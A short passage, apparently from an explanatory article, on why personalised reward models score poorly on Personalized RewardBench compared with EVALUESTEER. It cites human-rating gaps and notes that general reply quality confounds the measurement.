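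General quality probably contributes too. On meeting the personal criteria, human raters gave one kind of reply about 4.9 out of 5 and the other about 1.5. But they also rated the replies that met the criteria as more helpful in general, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. A reply that leaves out what the user wanted to know may be a worse answer for any user.

The simulated users in EVALUESTEER have opposing tastes, so a reply that suits one is wrong for another, and judging general quality doesn't help. In Personalized RewardBench, each question has only one user, so nobody wants the opposite answer. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation scored 49 to 68%, no better than most general ones. Ma and colleagues had to adapt several of the personalised models to use a single question per person, which gives a model little chance to learn anyone's lasting tastes.
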